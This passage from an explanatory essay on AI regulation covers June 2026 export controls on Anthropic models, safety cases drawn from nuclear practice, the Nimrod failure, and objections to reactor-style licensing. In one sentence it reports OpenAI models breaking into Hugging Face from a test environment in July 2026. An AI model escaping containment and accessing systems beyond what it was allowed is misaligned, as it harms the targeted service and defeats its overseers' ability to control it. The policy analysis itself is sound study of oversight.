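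Holding back a new model for even six weeks would delay any benefits it brings. The model may have better safeguards than the one it replaces, or may help people defend their networks. A licensing law would be worth having only if reviewers prevented enough harm in those weeks to outweigh the delayed benefits. The number of new leaders doesn't measure the harm prevented or the benefits delayed.

### The export controls of June 2026

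The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but its government can still take them off the market, as it did with Anthropic models in June 2026 through export controls.

Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so officials can use them without deciding whether a product is safe enough for ordinary use. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual public comment and court review. The government could therefore act against an AI model with far less explanation than it needs to approve a reactor. The NRC took years to permit the Kemmerer reactor and could not do so without a published safety evaluation, a letter from independent experts and a hearing.

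A proper technical review would have had to establish what the models could do that worried officials, who had measured it, and how much of the danger remained with Anthropic's safeguards working. It would also have had to establish whether people could get the same help from another company's model or one they could download, and what Anthropic would have to change to get its models back on sale. Without public answers, outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to a danger someone had measured or one they only suspected.

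CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers most export controls on commercial technology, so its testers were well placed to supply the evidence. But the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, so the episode is weak evidence that the government relies on expertise when it uses its strongest powers. An agency that can act quickly needs good technical advice even more than a slow one does, because it has less time to catch a mistake before it acts.

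### Licences, safety cases and the reactor model

Supporters of AI licensing want someone outside the company to be able to stop a dangerous release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could introduce this power in stages. Developers would first notify the government of very large training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment before training, and they might eventually need regulators' approval for the run. The final step would be a "release gate", where regulators could demand more tests, safeguards or training before a model went on sale.

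Belfield borrows the *safety case* from nuclear practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It suits a fast-moving technology because the regulator doesn't have to prescribe the tests. The developer chooses the argument, and reviewers look for its weakest step.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out four arguments a developer might use to show that its model is safe. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. A regulator would then need staff who could judge evidence about safeguards and the model's tendencies, and that evidence is much harder to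 gather.

A safety case that depends on several steps can be weaker than it looks. If there are four independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 81 per cent. A reviewer who approved each step separately could easily miss this.

Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and treated the work as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the plane. A law that requires safety cases therefore achieves little unless somebody competent tries to prove them wrong.

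Opponents of the reactor model object to its assumptions as well as its speed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even the AI Act, which is much lighter than reactor licensing, rests on the assumptions that officials can draw a clear boundary around a system when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. AI agents fit these assumptions badly. An agent that was harmless in testing may become dangerous when a customer connects it to a bank account, and a one-time licence or occasional checks may miss the change.

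A review at release can also come too late. OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule about public release would not have prevented the break-in. The earlier stages in Belfield's proposal might have helped, particularly if officials had examined the company's plans for containing its models. But the proposal uses computing power to decide which training runs need attention, and Belfield acknowledges that the case for it weakens if developers find other ways to improve their models. Caputo's work on reasoning models showed that developers have already found such ways.

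Another objection to licensing AI models is the cost. Few new AI companies could spend $500 million before they had a product to sell, as NuScale did, and the largest developers might welcome a system that kept competitors out. Licensing in one country also does little about a model that people can download from another.

Nuclear regulators are moving away from the slow case-by-case review that critics of AI licensing have in mind. In May 2026, the NRC proposed a rule that would allow very small reactors, and others with similarly low risks, to be licensed quickly and copied in large numbers. That works if the copies are nearly identical, because reviewers can study the design once and then check only the site and construction of each copy. Successive AI models differ more than these copies do, but a developer's test methods and security may change less than its models, and a regulator could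 review those once a year.

Requiring safety cases seems more useful for AI than copying reactor licensing in full. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the company, as the NRC does, without fixing a list of tests that would soon be out of date. A regulator could require one only when a model reached a set level of ability, and then have a few weeks to object. The regulator would need the power to delay the release, because a developer that could ignore an objection would have little reason to write a convincing case.

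The need for approval in advance also depends on whether the developer can withdraw a flawed model. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can switch it off when testers find a serious flaw, although some harm may already have happened. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can get all the copies back. The case for letting regulators refuse a release, as nuclear regulators can refuse a reactor license, is therefore strongest for very capable models that developers intend to let anyone download. A regulator with only a few experts should probably start with those models.
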